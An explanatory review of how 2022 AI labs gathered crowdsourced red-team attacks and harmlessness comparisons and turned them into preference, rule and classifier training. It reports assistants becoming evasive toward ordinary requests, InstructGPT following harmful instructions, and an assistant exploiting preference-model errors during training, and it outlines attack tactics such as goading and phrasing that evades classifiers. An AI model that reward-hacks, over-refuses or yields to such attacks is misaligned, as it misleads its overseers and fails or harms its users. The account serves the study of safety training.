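# Crowdsourced red-teaming and human harmlessness comparisons in 2022 language model training

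## What safety data early assistants needed and how it was used

In crowdsourced red-teaming, a developer pays crowdworkers, people hired through an online platform to do short tasks, to talk to a language model and try to make it produce something harmful. Each of these conversations is called an attack. The workers also judge the model's replies, and the developer turns their judgments into data for training the model to avoid harmful behaviour. Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta all used this kind of data in the chat assistants they presented in 2022.

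### From predicting text to following instructions

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Its training favours a likely continuation, which need not be a useful answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give examples from OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. When they showed it some code and asked what one list in it was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but one would expect it, because writing assignments on web pages often appear in lists.

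OpenAI's remedy was to train its model further on human judgments. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs, which led to InstructGPT in March 2022. The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

When OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, it put helpfulness to the user first and left the handling of harmful requests to later work. InstructGPT therefore followed most instructions, including harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that InstructGPT's lack of harmlessness training is perhaps the main contrast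 with their own work at Anthropic. This is broadly fair. OpenAI had screened its contractors for their ability to spot harmful text and asked them to take toxic language into account, but it had not trained the model on data from people deliberately trying to misuse it.

### Why harmful replies had to be provoked

Ordinary use would not have supplied the missing safety data. OpenAI's contractors ticked a box whenever an output contained violent or sexual content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. They ticked these boxes so rarely for responses to customers' prompts that Ouyang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between their models on these measures.

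Meta had a similar experience with a chatbot that it opened to the American public in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that users flagged 0.16% of 9,197 messages from the largest version, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate. At that rate, a developer would have to collect more than 600,000 messages to get a thousand flagged ones. The figure is only a rough guide to how often the bot produced such messages, because users do not report everything that offends them and a safety filter had already removed some replies.

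A low rate of flagged replies in friendly conversation is also weak evidence of safety. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, one trained only on Reddit discussions and the other trained further on civil conversations between crowdworkers. In friendly small talk, an automatic classifier flagged 8.1% of the Reddit-only version's replies and 1.8% of the other's. Both versions then replied in 180 conversations in which people had been goading a chatbot. Human raters found 57.2% of the Reddit-only version's replies acceptable, and 55.0% of the other's.

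The two tests use different scales, since a classifier judged one and people judged the other. Many of the rejected replies were also mild, and 18.3% of the second version's replies fell into a class that raters guessed fewer than one person in ten would call unsafe. But each test applies the same standard to both versions. The civil training made the bot more polite in everyday conversation but gave it no visible protection against provocation.

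DeepMind also had few examples of harmful output to work from. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) found that their starting model produced harmful language only infrequently or when users behaved adversarially, so they could not base a list of forbidden behaviour on the failures they had seen. They took likely harms from the research literature, wrote rules against them, and then looked for cases in which the model would break the rules.

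### One conversation, from the screen to the changed model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) defines red-teaming as adversarially probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. The paper describes Anthropic's procedure in enough detail to follow a single attack through it.

The crowdworker reads a warning about upsetting content and an instruction to make an AI assistant behave badly. The worker types a short description of the planned attack, then sends a first message, such as a request for help with a bank robbery. The screen shows two replies. One might suggest finding out when the guards change shift, while the other declines to help. The worker clicks on the more harmful reply, and the conversation continues from there. After about four exchanges, the worker rates the attack's success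 from 0 to 4 and starts a new one. Each paid task consists of five attacks. The assistant may be any of several models, and the worker does not know which one is answering.

Each click is a harmlessness comparison, a human judgment of which of two replies is more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues showed workers two replies because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a second reply gives the worker another chance to catch a failure. They also needed the pairs as data for the next step. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

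Engineers next train a second language model, called a preference model or reward model, on many thousands of comparisons to predict which reply people will judge less harmful. The model takes in a conversation that ends with a reply and gives that reply a single numerical score. In the example, the refusal should score high and the advice about the guards low. The gap between two scores corresponds to the probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other. Once trained, the model can score any number of new replies in place of a human judge.

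Anthropic used these scores in two ways. One was rejection sampling, which leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant generates 16 replies to the same message, the preference model ranks them, and the user sees only the best one. In the red-teaming interface, the worker saw the best two.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the assistant's parameters. The assistant answers a stored prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A small penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. Bai and colleagues had about half a million prompts, most of them written by a language model in imitation of human ones. RLHF requires extra computing power only during training, while rejection sampling requires it every time someone uses the assistant.

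The next worker who asks about robbing a bank should then get an assistant that is less likely to help, and any failures this worker finds can go into the next round of training. Anthropic ran this cycle mainly for helpfulness. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers newly trained models roughly once a week, but the data from those weeks contained no attacks. Nearly all of their harmlessness comparisons came from attacks on the project's first assistant, which had learned from sample dialogues of good behaviour and not from human feedback.

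Harmlessness comparisons made up about a quarter of the data. The rest came from a separate task, in which crowdworkers asked the assistant for ordinary help and chose the better of two replies. Anthropic needed both kinds because an assistant can avoid all harm by declining every request, and some of the company's early models became evasive. The two kinds of judgment conflicted so strongly that when Bai and colleagues trained a preference model mainly on one, it did much worse than chance at predicting the other.

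### The origin in "Build it Break it Fix it"

The cycle of attacking a system and then repairing it predates these assistants. Programmers used it in 2016 to write secure software. In 2017, language researchers adopted only the attack step, with one team building systems and another constructing examples that exposed their faults. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) restored the repair step in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) and used crowdworkers as the attackers.

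The researchers targeted a classifier, a program that sorts messages into "safe" and "offensive". They built it by training the language model BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. "Offensive" meant not fit to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. A worker could score up to five points per session and had two tries at each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them and sent the workers back, for three rounds in all. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

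The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Having to beat two classifiers does not explain the fall, because the original one almost never caught a message that the retrained one had missed. Workers also turned to negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and insults that depend on knowledge of the world. Only 1.2% of the messages that fooled the classifier in the third round contained profanity, compared with 18.2% of the offensive messages written by a comparison group that had no classifier to beat. The word "not" was more than three times as common in the third-round messages as in the comparison group's.

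Dinan and colleagues found that training a classifier on such messages improved its detection of them more than training on the same amount of ordinary offensive data. They measured this with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On held-out messages from all three rounds, the classifier with three rounds of adversarial training scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary offensive data. However, adversarial training lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

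The repairs also worked only against the kind of attack that had prompted them. When workers next tested the classifier, now trained three times, they had to continue an existing conversation, and their average score rose again to 2.89. The classifier had been trained only on single messages, so it was poorly equipped to detect remarks that were harmless alone but cruel as replies.

### From the classifier to the chatbot

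Dinan and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by suggesting the same approach for models that generate text. Two of the four authors, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, pursued this with other colleagues in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) project. In the 2019 work, people wrote offensive messages that the classifier failed to detect, whereas in BAD the chatbot had to produce the offensive message. A crowdworker chatted with a bot for 14 turns, tried to provoke it into offensive replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels.

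Training on attacks against the new target improved classifier performance. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the older data, including the messages from "Build it Break it Fix it", and it reached an F1 score of 60.7 on held-out BAD conversations. A classifier of the same size that was also trained on BAD conversations reached 80.8. It still reached 78.3 without the earlier turns of each conversation, so most of the gain came from the attacks themselves. However, the training and test conversations came from the same campaign, and the gain may be smaller against attackers who use other approaches.

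The efforts that shaped the safety training of 2022 followed from there.

| Date | Effort | Size of model | Purpose | What the attacks trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | BAD (Meta) | Up to 2.7 billion parameters | Make open-ended chatbots safer without making them dull | A classifier that screens messages |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | 52 billion | Train one assistant to be both helpful and harmless | A preference model, then the assistant |
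| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | 175 billion | Study a chatbot that improves through public use | A screening classifier, from the 2019 and BAD data |
| September 2022 | Anthropic's red-team study | 2.7, 13 and 52 billion | Measure how size and safety training affect attacks, and publish the attacks | The preference model already used in April |
| September 2022 | Sparrow (DeepMind) | 70 billion | Answer questions, with evidence from the web, while keeping to written rules | A rule model, then the assistant |

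Meta handled safety largely outside the chatbot. In BlenderBot 3, a separate classifier checked the user's messages and the bot's planned replies, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Shuster and colleagues preferred this to training the bot to give safe replies because their evaluations had shown that the separate classifier was safer and the conversation no less engaging. Anthropic instead used its red-team attacks to change the assistant's own behaviour.

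DeepMind did the same with Sparrow but split the work differently. Some raters chose the best of several replies, and their choices were used to train a preference model. Others received one rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had. Those judgements were used to train a rule model, a classifier that estimates whether a dialogue has broken a given rule. Glaese and colleagues then used the scores from both models in reinforcement learning.

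### The choices in running a campaign

Developers had no established method for red-teaming, and Ganguli and colleagues write that they were often unsure how to proceed, even after reading the earlier work. Developers had to decide first who would attack the model and then what instructions to give them. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States without knowing their areas of expertise, so it could expect variety but not specialist knowledge. It let them choose their own topics, which could reveal unexpected failures, while DeepMind assigned its attackers one rule per conversation to focus their effort on a known weakness.

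The unit of judgment also varied. Workers judged single replies at Meta, pairs of replies at Anthropic, and whole dialogues at DeepMind. Developers also had to decide how far to trust the labels, since honest people can disagree about what is harmful. Meta paid for second opinions, while Anthropic spot-checked its workers' writing and did not select workers by how often they agreed with others. Finally, developers had to test the trained model with new attacks, because old ones were not enough. The Facebook classifier had withstood its third round of attackers fairly well, but it became easier to fool once workers could use the rest of the conversation.

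## Recruiting crowdworkers and telling them how to attack

### Who the attackers were

Anthropic collected its attacks between November 2021 and June 2022 from 324 workers on two platforms. Of these, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where employers post small tasks at a fixed price. The other 17 came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so even the lowest rate came to at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage in 2022. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, because they could pay by the hour there, but MTurk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. Ganguli and colleagues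 estimated that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for the red-team dataset, and that its total cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times that.

Only 115 of the 324 workers filled in a demographic survey. About four in five respondents were white. About two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. None was under 25, and only one was Hispanic. Anthropic collected the attacks anonymously, so it could not check whether people from different backgrounds attacked the model in different ways.

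DeepMind was more selective, recruiting through an online crowdsourcing platform but accepting only UK residents who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. The resulting group was 81% white and 54% female, and about a third had a postgraduate degree. DeepMind's policy was to pay workers at least the living wage where they lived.

DeepMind also trained each worker on five to ten practice tasks before they started on real data. The researchers wrote the tasks, and workers saw the right answer and an explanation after each one. People who judged replies then took a further test of questions with clear answers, and Glaese and colleagues used data only from those who got at least 75% right. The attackers took an easier test, with some simple questions about the instructions.

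Meta hired English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States for BAD. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them a narrow, Western view of what is offensive, which would not be enough for other languages and countries.

Google relied much less on crowdworkers for its attacks. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of chat models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers, all in the United States, tried to provoke the models. Google's demographic figures cover 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers, and may include some people more than once. More than half of the respondents were between 25 and 34, and 44% had a graduate or professional degree.

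None of these groups closely resembled the general public. Most of the attackers also had no known expertise in dangerous subjects, which matters because they judged the model's replies. If a worker asks how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, only someone who knows about explosives or chemistry can tell whether the answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that workers could mark attacks that need an expert's judgement, or that developers could bring in specialist organisations to attack the model.

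### Selecting workers by their writing

OpenAI had screened its InstructGPT contractors for their ability to spot harmful text. Anthropic, which used a quicker test, began with US workers who held MTurk's "master" qualification because conversations from the general and international pools seemed considerably worse. It based this impression on spot checks, not a systematic comparison.

Bai and colleagues then reviewed the most productive workers, about 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They put the good ones on a list of "select" workers, who stayed with the project throughout. Anthropic banned a small number of people whose work was very poor, and vetted its Upwork workers in a similar way. It did not filter anyone by how accurately they chose the more harmful or more helpful reply.

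The researchers selected workers by their writing rather than their labels for two main reasons. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its replies, and writing is much easier to check than labels. Checking labels requires deciding the right answer for each pair of replies, and Anthropic had chosen to let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. The researchers also hoped that a large and varied dataset, in which individual errors partly cancel out, would be as good a use of resources as a smaller, more carefully checked one. If they had selected workers who agreed with them, the model would have learned mostly the researchers' own view of harm.

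Selecting workers for their writing risked choosing poor judges. When Bai and colleagues later compared about 320 pairs of replies themselves, they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. Selecting for writing therefore did not produce labels that the researchers would reliably have endorsed. This does not disprove their theory, because they did not compare good writers with bad ones, and the researchers may sometimes have been wrong.

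Anthropic told the workers that lying is not helpful but had not expected them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Errors are also less likely to cancel out when about 20 people produce most of the data, because one person's consistent mistake can affect thousands of labels.

Anthropic kept a list of regular workers and invited them to a Slack channel where they could report problems. Some pointed out that the assistant took longer to answer when it used rejection sampling, which reduced their hourly earnings, so Anthropic raised the pay for those conversations.

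However, regular workers also gain experience. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their workforce probably improved during the project. Xu and colleagues warn against using the BAD conversations to rank Meta's chatbots because the workers' experience and skill varied over the months of collection. A model attacked by experienced workers may look less safe than one attacked by beginners.

### Four kinds of instruction

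The laboratories gave their attackers quite different tasks.

| Laboratory | What the attacker had to do | What counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make the assistant behave badly, on any topic | Whatever the worker considered harmful |
| Meta | Chat naturally while goading the bot into unsafe replies | The worker's own judgement, with a guess at how many people would agree |
| Google | Try to provoke an unsafe reply at every exchange | A written definition with a long list of examples |
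| DeepMind | Steer a reasonable conversation towards breaking one named rule | A breach of that rule |

Anthropic gave its workers a short list of example topics and otherwise left them largely free. It asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stay on one topic per attack. The argument for this is that nobody can list in advance all the harm a general-purpose model might do, so it makes sense to let several hundred people look for it wherever they like.

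The weakness of open-ended instructions is that workers try only the attacks that occur to them. The training data for Anthropic's models included computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They had decided against mentioning this possibility in the instructions because they did not want to restrict the workers' creativity. They were unsure how much guidance to give, and suggested that combining open-ended attacks with attacks on a set list of harms might be worthwhile.

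Meta's workers had to keep the conversation natural. A BAD conversation had 14 turns, counting messages from both sides, or about seven exchanges. Anthropic's conversations were shorter, mostly between one and four turns. A longer conversation gives the attacker time to set up a reply that is offensive only because of what came before, the kind of remark that the classifier in "Build it Break it Fix it" had failed to detect.

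Goading is also a realistic way to test a public chatbot. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) cite research showing that people swear more and are more aggressive with bots than with people. They also cite work suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse.

On the other hand, telling workers to goad a chatbot invites crude attacks. More than 42% of the BAD conversations contained at least three human messages that were offensive or asked inappropriate questions. Meta's bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but only 12.9% of inoffensive ones, so workers who wanted to succeed had good reason to be rude. This data is useful for protecting a chatbot against abusive users, but probably less useful against polite users who want help with a crime.

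Google gave its attackers a definition of an unsafe statement that covered anything "harmful, biased, misinformative, incomprehensible, or otherwise undesirable". Detailed lists explaining the definition included slurs and instructions for violence, but also investment advice, claims about medical issues and statements for or against a political candidate. Many people would not think of the last three as harmful, so attackers without a list would probably not have looked for them.

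The instructions told participants to be "as creatively provocative as possible on each turn". When they got an unsafe reply, they clicked a thumbs-down button and could add a reason. Each conversation ended after five exchanges if the participant had succeeded by then, and otherwise continued for up to ten. The limit kept participants from spending long on a failing approach. Google also ran separate sessions for ordinary conversation and for sensitive topics, which gave it examples of how the model behaved when nobody was attacking it.

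A long list of rules also has disadvantages. The attackers had to remember it while thinking of a new provocation at every exchange, and Thoppilan and colleagues accept that no set of rules can cover every safety problem.

DeepMind avoided the first of these difficulties by showing workers one rule at a time. In one example, it told workers that Sparrow sometimes broke its rule against making assumptions about the user that the conversation did not support. Each worker had to choose a topic on which this might happen, have a "reasonable conversation" and try to steer Sparrow into breaking the rule. Because workers might get a different rule for each conversation, DeepMind kept each rule short and understandable on its own.

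This approach lets the developer choose what the attacks target. Without being told to, few people would test whether a chatbot makes unjustified assumptions about them. DeepMind could test each of Sparrow's 23 rules and collect more attacks on the ones the model broke most often. The worker's final judgement was also simpler because it concerned one rule rather than harm in general.

The drawback is that nobody looks for harm the rules do not mention. Glaese and colleagues say their rules are not comprehensive and would need substantial expansion before real-world use. They also added a general rule against harmful statements, which let them test whether specific rules worked better.

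The four laboratories used different models and workers, so their results cannot show which instruction is best. Google's list falls between Anthropic's open invitation and DeepMind's single rule, because it widened what attackers looked for but still let them choose the topic.

### Protecting the workers

Red-teamers are paid to look at upsetting material, as are the content moderators who remove harmful posts from social media, but red-teamers also have to write some of it. Before designing protections for its red-teamers, Anthropic reviewed research on moderators and interviewed professionals who had worked on moderators' safety at large technology companies.

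Anthropic showed all of its red-team workers a specific warning about the content before they started. Letting them choose their own topics also protected them, because the instructions told them to attack only within their own tolerance for risk. Anthropic often invited them to switch to asking the assistant for ordinary help. It also told them that it might publish the conversations without their names, and warned them not to include personal information.

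Google's participants signed a consent form and learned that the chatbot had no active safety filters. They could end a session if they felt uncomfortable and withdraw from the study at any time. Google promised not to link their remarks to them or release the data outside the company. These promises may have mattered to employees, because Google was asking them to say things they would not feel comfortable saying in real life.

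DeepMind assigned the rules, so its workers had less control over the subject. It let them skip any task or rule without penalty. It also limited how many examples it collected for each harmful subject and how often a worker could see certain kinds of harm. It raised these limits only if workers reported no ill effects. An ethical review committee examined the study, including the pay. Anthropic's ethical review was informal and internal.

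The professionals Anthropic interviewed recommended paying workers for their time rather than by the task, since quotas add to the stress of working with harmful content. Anthropic nevertheless paid its MTurk workers, who made up about 95% of its attackers, a fixed price per task. It encouraged them to take breaks, but they earned nothing during a break. Payment by the task also rewards speed, and some workers responded by reusing the same attack with a few words changed.

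Anthropic gave more protection to the people who reviewed finished attacks. In this separate task, workers read a sample of 1,000 conversations that others had written, rated how successful each attack was and labelled its subject. Ganguli and colleagues considered this potentially riskier than attacking. Reviewers, unlike attackers, did not choose the subject. The researchers therefore restricted the task to Upwork workers, with whom they had a closer relationship, and paid them at least $20 an hour. Reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it. They also shared a Slack channel with the researchers and each other, because the professionals had stressed the value of social support.

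### What the well-being surveys found

Anthropic asked its reviewers to rate how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). "Upset" averaged 0.31, the highest of the negative emotions, and "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" each averaged 0.24. "Attentive" scored highest overall, at 1.73. Some reviewers added comments such as "These tasks are so fun".

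These averages come from only 49 responses by 15 people, and there are several reasons to think they are too favourable. The survey was optional, and Anthropic originally planned to send it after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, so anyone who found the work distressing and stopped early would probably not have received it. The researchers sent it by hand, which made the responses irregular, and through the Slack channel they used to manage the work, which may have discouraged complaints even though the responses were anonymous. An average can also hide one person's serious distress. Most importantly, the figures cover only reviewers, who had good protections and hourly pay, so they are weak evidence about the several hundred people who carried out the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues report that the attackers enjoyed their work too, but publish no comparable figures.

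After each task that involved a rule about harm, DeepMind asked its attackers whether the language had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without harmful language. Workers reported a more negative effect in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%). Among 209 raters who read finished conversations and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule, 13 (6.2%) reported a more negative effect. The higher figure for raters fits Anthropic's view that reviewing is the riskier task, although the comparison rests on only 25 negative responses.

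Both percentages are far lower than in earlier research. Glaese and colleagues note that 62.3% of the toxic-text labellers Welbl and colleagues surveyed in 2021 reported a more negative effect than from other language tasks. The difference surprised Glaese and colleagues, who suggested that mixing harmful subjects with harmless ones and letting workers skip tasks might have helped, but they did not test this.

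A simpler possible explanation is that many of DeepMind's attackers saw nothing harmful. In two pilot studies with 120 workers in total, 106 said they had not been exposed to harmful language. If the proportion was the same in the main study, only about 60 of the 533 surveys came from people who had seen any, and 12 negative responses would be about a fifth of those. This estimate is rough, since the main study may have exposed more people than the pilots did, but it shows that the rate of negative responses depends heavily on whether people who saw no harmful language are counted.

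Self-selection affects DeepMind's figures as well. People who expected to find the work upsetting could decline it, and those who disliked it could leave, while those who stayed could fill in a survey after every task. The survey asked about the task the worker had just finished, so it could also have missed later effects. The option to skip gave workers incomplete protection. One worker pointed out that merely being asked to consider a subject could be distressing. Raters had to read a conversation before deciding whether to skip it, and two of them said they had skipped one about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable.

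In written comments, some attackers worried about what their own messages implied about them. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and added that they did not believe those things. DeepMind then revised its instructions to tell workers it understood that the conversations might not reflect their actual beliefs.

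## Turning attacks into labels a model can learn from

Before engineers can train a model on the transcript of an attack, someone has to judge the replies and record the judgement in a form usable for training. Anthropic, Meta and DeepMind each recorded different information, which affected what their models could learn.

### One exchange, three labels

Suppose a user complains that a flatmate keeps eating their food, and asks how to get back at him. The chatbot has two possible replies. One suggests hiding a lot of chilli powder in some leftovers and putting them at the front of the fridge. The other says that all students are selfish and advises the user to talk to the flatmate.

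At Anthropic, the worker sees both replies and clicks on the more harmful one, probably the chilli reply. The worker also uses a row of buttons to show how strong the preference is. The label in that case records only that the chilli reply is more harmful than the student reply.

At Meta, the worker sees one reply and guesses how much of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half. Choosing "almost nobody" amounts to calling the reply safe. A worker might guess that less than half would object to the chilli, and less than 10% to the remark about students.

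At DeepMind, the worker starts the conversation with one rule in mind, such as the rule against stereotypes and other "harmful generalising statements about groups of people". At the end, the worker chooses one of five verdicts, from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The student reply probably breaks this rule, while the chilli reply definitely follows it because it has nothing to do with stereotypes.

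Workers therefore label the chilli reply as the worse of two replies at Anthropic, somewhat unsafe at Meta and acceptable at DeepMind, though none of them has made a mistake.

### Why Anthropic's workers chose the worse reply

At Anthropic, the conversation continued from the reply the worker clicked on. In the example, the worker might next ask how to make sure the flatmate takes a large mouthful. Each choice led the assistant further into bad behaviour, whereas conversations in the helpfulness task tended to improve as they went on.

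Bai and colleagues had workers choose the more harmful reply so that the workers could "fully trick and exploit" the models, which suited Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour. In early versions of the experiment, workers sometimes had to choose the less harmful reply while trying to provoke harm, so an attacker who had finally obtained a bad reply had to reject it and continue from the good one. Some workers found this confusing, and it often led to errors. Choosing the more harmful reply, however, meant that the data contained few good answers to conversations that had already gone wrong, which contributed to the models' evasiveness.

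A preference model has to give better replies higher scores, so the engineers reversed the labels before training. A click on the chilli reply now counted as a preference for the student reply. This put the harmlessness comparisons in the same form as the helpfulness ones, so one preference model could learn from both.

The engineers also left out every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference. They weighted the rest equally, so a fairly slight preference counted as much as a very strong one. The data contained no ties.

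### From comparisons to scores

The preference model gives each reply a score, written r. Bai and colleagues use this formula for the probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A is the student reply, with a score of 1.5, and B is the chilli reply, with a score of −0.5. The difference r_B − r_A is −2, and exp(−2) is about 0.135. The probability is therefore 1/1.135, or about 0.88.

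The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would give the same probability, so a score of 1.5 alone does not mean that a reply is acceptable. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of 2 between preference scores corresponds to about 350 rating points.

During training, the computer compares each prediction with the human label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the formula for the loss used with preference data, known as cross-entropy. When the label names a winner, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that winner. The loss is −ln(0.88), or 0.13, if the person judged the student reply better, and −ln(0.119), or 2.13, if the person judged the chilli reply better.

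The model also learns more from labels it predicted badly. Each label pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the losing reply. If the model gave one reply a 0.88 probability of winning, that strength is 0.12 when the label agrees with the prediction and 0.88 when it doesn't, so the unexpected label has about seven times as much effect.

One unusual label does not ruin the model, because other workers judge similar pairs. If 88 out of 100 people preferred the student reply, the average loss would be lowest when the two replies' scores differed by about 2. Training would therefore move the scores towards that difference, which reproduces the 88-to-12 split.

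Bai and colleagues tested the formula on comparisons kept out of training. For preference models trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted probabilities matched people's choices very closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the formula predicted.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already found, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), that models that learned from ranked replies performed much better than models that learned to imitate good ones, and often gained more from an increase in size. Bai and colleagues also adopted that study's extra stage of preliminary training, intended to reduce the number of human comparisons a preference model needs.

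### From scores to a reward

In RLHF, the score becomes a reward, from which Anthropic subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = r − 0.001 × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the assistant's probabilities for different replies have changed since the start of training. In Anthropic's training it usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. If D is 50, a reply that scores 1.5 earns a reward of 1.45. Bai and colleagues thought such a small penalty probably had little effect and might be unnecessary.

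The penalty is there because a preference model is most reliable on replies that resemble its training data. Reinforcement learning favours any reply that scores well, even if the preference model has overrated it. To look for this problem, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant with one preference model and scored its replies with both. The two gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

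Bai and colleagues used the score directly as the reward because it was simple and earlier researchers had done it, but they saw no other good reason to. With this reward, an improvement from −4 to −2 counts as much as one from 2 to 4. They suggested that a stronger penalty for bad behaviour might do more to improve the model's worst replies.

### DeepMind's rule model and preference models

Before training, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the five verdicts to two labels. They merged "definitely break" with "probably break", merged the two "follow" verdicts, and discarded every "unsure" verdict.

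They made the rule model by further training Chinchilla, the language model they also used to build Sparrow. Its input is a conversation followed by a question about whether Sparrow followed a particular rule. They trained it to assign the highest probability to the correct answer, "Yes" or "No". If the conversation contains the remark about students and the question is about stereotypes, the correct answer is "No". The probabilities of the two answers give a score between 0 and 1.

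The wording of the rule is part of the input, so one model can handle all 23 rules. Because the conversation comes before the rule, the computer can process it once and reuse the result for each rule. Checking many rules therefore takes little more computation than checking one.

For the preference data, raters usually chose among two to five replies to an unfinished conversation. The preference model's probability for each reply is exp(r) for that reply divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the replies. With two replies, this is the same as Anthropic's formula. The engineers also added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison, to teach the model to give low scores to irrelevant replies.

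If a rater marked all the replies as bad, the engineers trained the model as if the rater had chosen an imaginary extra reply with a score of 0. Suppose a rater rejects both replies in the flatmate example, which have scores of 1.5 and −0.5. Leaving aside the random reply, the model gives the imaginary one a probability of 1/(1 + 4.48 + 0.61), or 0.16, and the loss is 1.81. Training then lowers both real scores. Glaese and colleagues also kept the average score close to 0, so a negative score indicates that a reply is worse than average, whereas Anthropic's scores had no such reference point.

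DeepMind trained two preference models, one on all the comparisons, including replies that quoted evidence from the web, and the other only on replies without evidence. Using both improved performance, although Glaese and colleagues hoped one model would be enough once they had more data.

### Combining preferences and rules

DeepMind used the scores in reranking, its version of rejection sampling. Sparrow writes eight replies, four of them based on web searches, and the user sees the one with the highest combined score:

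combined score = Q × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Q is the probability, estimated by the preference model trained on all the comparisons, that a rater would prefer the reply to one with an average score. Each p is the rule model's probability that Sparrow has followed one of the n rules. The second part of the formula is the geometric mean of these probabilities. One low value reduces this mean more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

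For example, suppose a reply has a probability of 0.99 for each of 22 rules and 0.05 for the rule against stereotypes. The ordinary average is 0.95, while the geometric mean is 0.87. If the probability for the stereotype rule were 0.001, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.73.

Even so, breaking a rule does not disqualify a reply. If the reply with the stereotype has a Q of 0.8, its combined score is 0.70. Sparrow would show it to the user instead of a reply with a probability of 0.99 for every rule but a Q of only 0.6, because that reply's combined score is 0.59.

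In reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues added the scores instead of multiplying them. Sparrow's reward for a reply was a preference score from both preference models plus the average of its rule scores, with small deductions for length and a large one for incorrect formatting. The team first rescaled the preference and rule scores so that those with a wider range would not have more influence. They also penalised drift from the starting model, to stop Sparrow from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

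A high preference score can make up for a broken rule here too. Glaese and colleagues suspected that the preference data sometimes rewarded rule-breaking replies, because many of the raters who chose the best reply had never worked on the rule tasks and might not have known the rules existed.

DeepMind used the attacks in reinforcement learning as well as in training the rule model. It cut off human conversations, including some of the attacks, at random points and had Sparrow continue them, so Sparrow trained on situations that attackers had created.

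### Meta's checked labels and safety filter

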